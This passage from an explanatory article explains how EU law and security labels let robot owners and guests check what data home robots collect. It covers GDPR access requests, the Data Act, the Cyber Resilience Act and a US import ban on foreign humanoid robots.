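An offline robot can still record. The lawnmower had stored more than 8.4 gigabytes of data, including camera images and a point cloud of the property. If an owner reconnects such a robot for an update, or sends it in for repair, months of recordings could leave the property all at once. Keeping a robot offline therefore protects past recordings only if the robot deletes them before it next connects.

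### Asking the company what it holds

None of these technical checks shows what a company does with data it has already received. For that, people depend on the law. These are the main European rules as of December 2026, along with the voluntary labels:

| Rule | When it applies | Does it check privacy claims? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Since May 2018 | Yes, but through the company's own answer |
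| Data Act | Since 12 September 2025, with design duties for products put on the market after 12 September 2026 | Partly, by giving owners the data |
| Radio equipment rules | Cybersecurity duties since 1 August 2025 | Only a little |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Not yet |
| Security labels | Voluntary | Rarely |

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company whether it holds personal data about them, get a copy, and find out why the company has it and how long it will keep it. The company must normally reply within a month. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that, if asked, the company must generally name who received the data, rather than describe them as "service providers". A robot's owner could therefore learn which labelling company received a video. A guest has the same right, but may have to help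 the company find them in somebody else's recordings.

When someone asks for a copy of their data, the company decides what to include. An owner can test the company's answer by reading out an unusual sentence near the robot, noting the date, and requesting a copy of their data a week later. If the copy includes the sentence, the robot recorded it. If it doesn't, the company may never have had the sentence, may have deleted it or may be leaving it out. Records of the robot's network traffic also help. If the robot has uploaded 2 gigabytes and the company returns only 2 megabytes, the company should explain the difference.

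A data protection authority can demand access to a company's premises and equipment. This is the most thorough check available, but authorities can investigate only a few companies at a time and would struggle to inspect servers in China.

The Data Act is more useful for telemetry. It gives the user of a connected product a right to any data, personal or not, that the product generates and the maker can readily obtain. The owner of a G1 in Europe should therefore be able to ask Unitree for the five-minute reports. Before the sale, the seller must also explain what type of data the product generates, roughly how much, and whether it stores them on the device or on a server. With that explanation, buyers would have known much of what Alias had to discover.

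But the Act's rights belong to the product's user, so guests can't rely on them. Its preamble also excludes content that users record, and it is unclear whether that exclusion covers video a robot takes by itself.

### Security rules and labels

The EU's radio equipment rules apply to nearly every robot with Wi-Fi that handles personal data. They require safeguards for the personal data and privacy "of the user and of the subscriber", which doesn't obviously include a visitor. Makers can generally assess their own products against a European standard. It deals mainly with passwords, encryption and updates, though it also covers how users delete their data. The unencrypted lawnmower would probably fail an honest assessment, but a robot that sent a family's video to its maker over a properly encrypted connection could pass.

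Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers must now warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in their product, and send more details within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. The duty depends on evidence that somebody malicious has used the flaw, so it might not have covered the DJI Romo incident, in which a curious owner gained access to thousands of strangers' vacuums and reported the problem. It doesn't cover the maker's own data collection, because a robot that sends telemetry as designed has no flaw to report.

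From December 2027, the Act will address privacy more directly by requiring products to process only the data they need for their intended purpose. A market inspector could then object to a vacuum that uploads sound for no reason. But for most products, the maker will assess its own compliance with this rule too, and the maker also describes the intended purpose.

Security labels give buyers some information about how well a device resists attack. Singapore's scheme has four levels, and the highest requires a laboratory to try to break into the product. Germany's label rests mainly on the maker's own declaration, with checks by the national cybersecurity agency afterwards. The American Cyber Trust Mark lost its lead administrator in December 2025, and it is unclear how far it has recovered. Some of the standards behind such labels call for makers to tell customers which sensors and telemetry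 a device has. But trying to break into a robot only tests whether a stranger can get its video, so the maker could still be taking more video than it admits.

Governments can also restrict robots by country of origin instead of inspecting them. Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reported that the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots in July 2026 on national security grounds. China called this protectionism. The ban may make sense for military sites, where a mistake would do serious harm and nobody has time to take every robot apart. But country of origin is a poor guide to privacy in a household, since the ban would exclude a foreign humanoid that never connects to anything and allow an American one that streams video all day.
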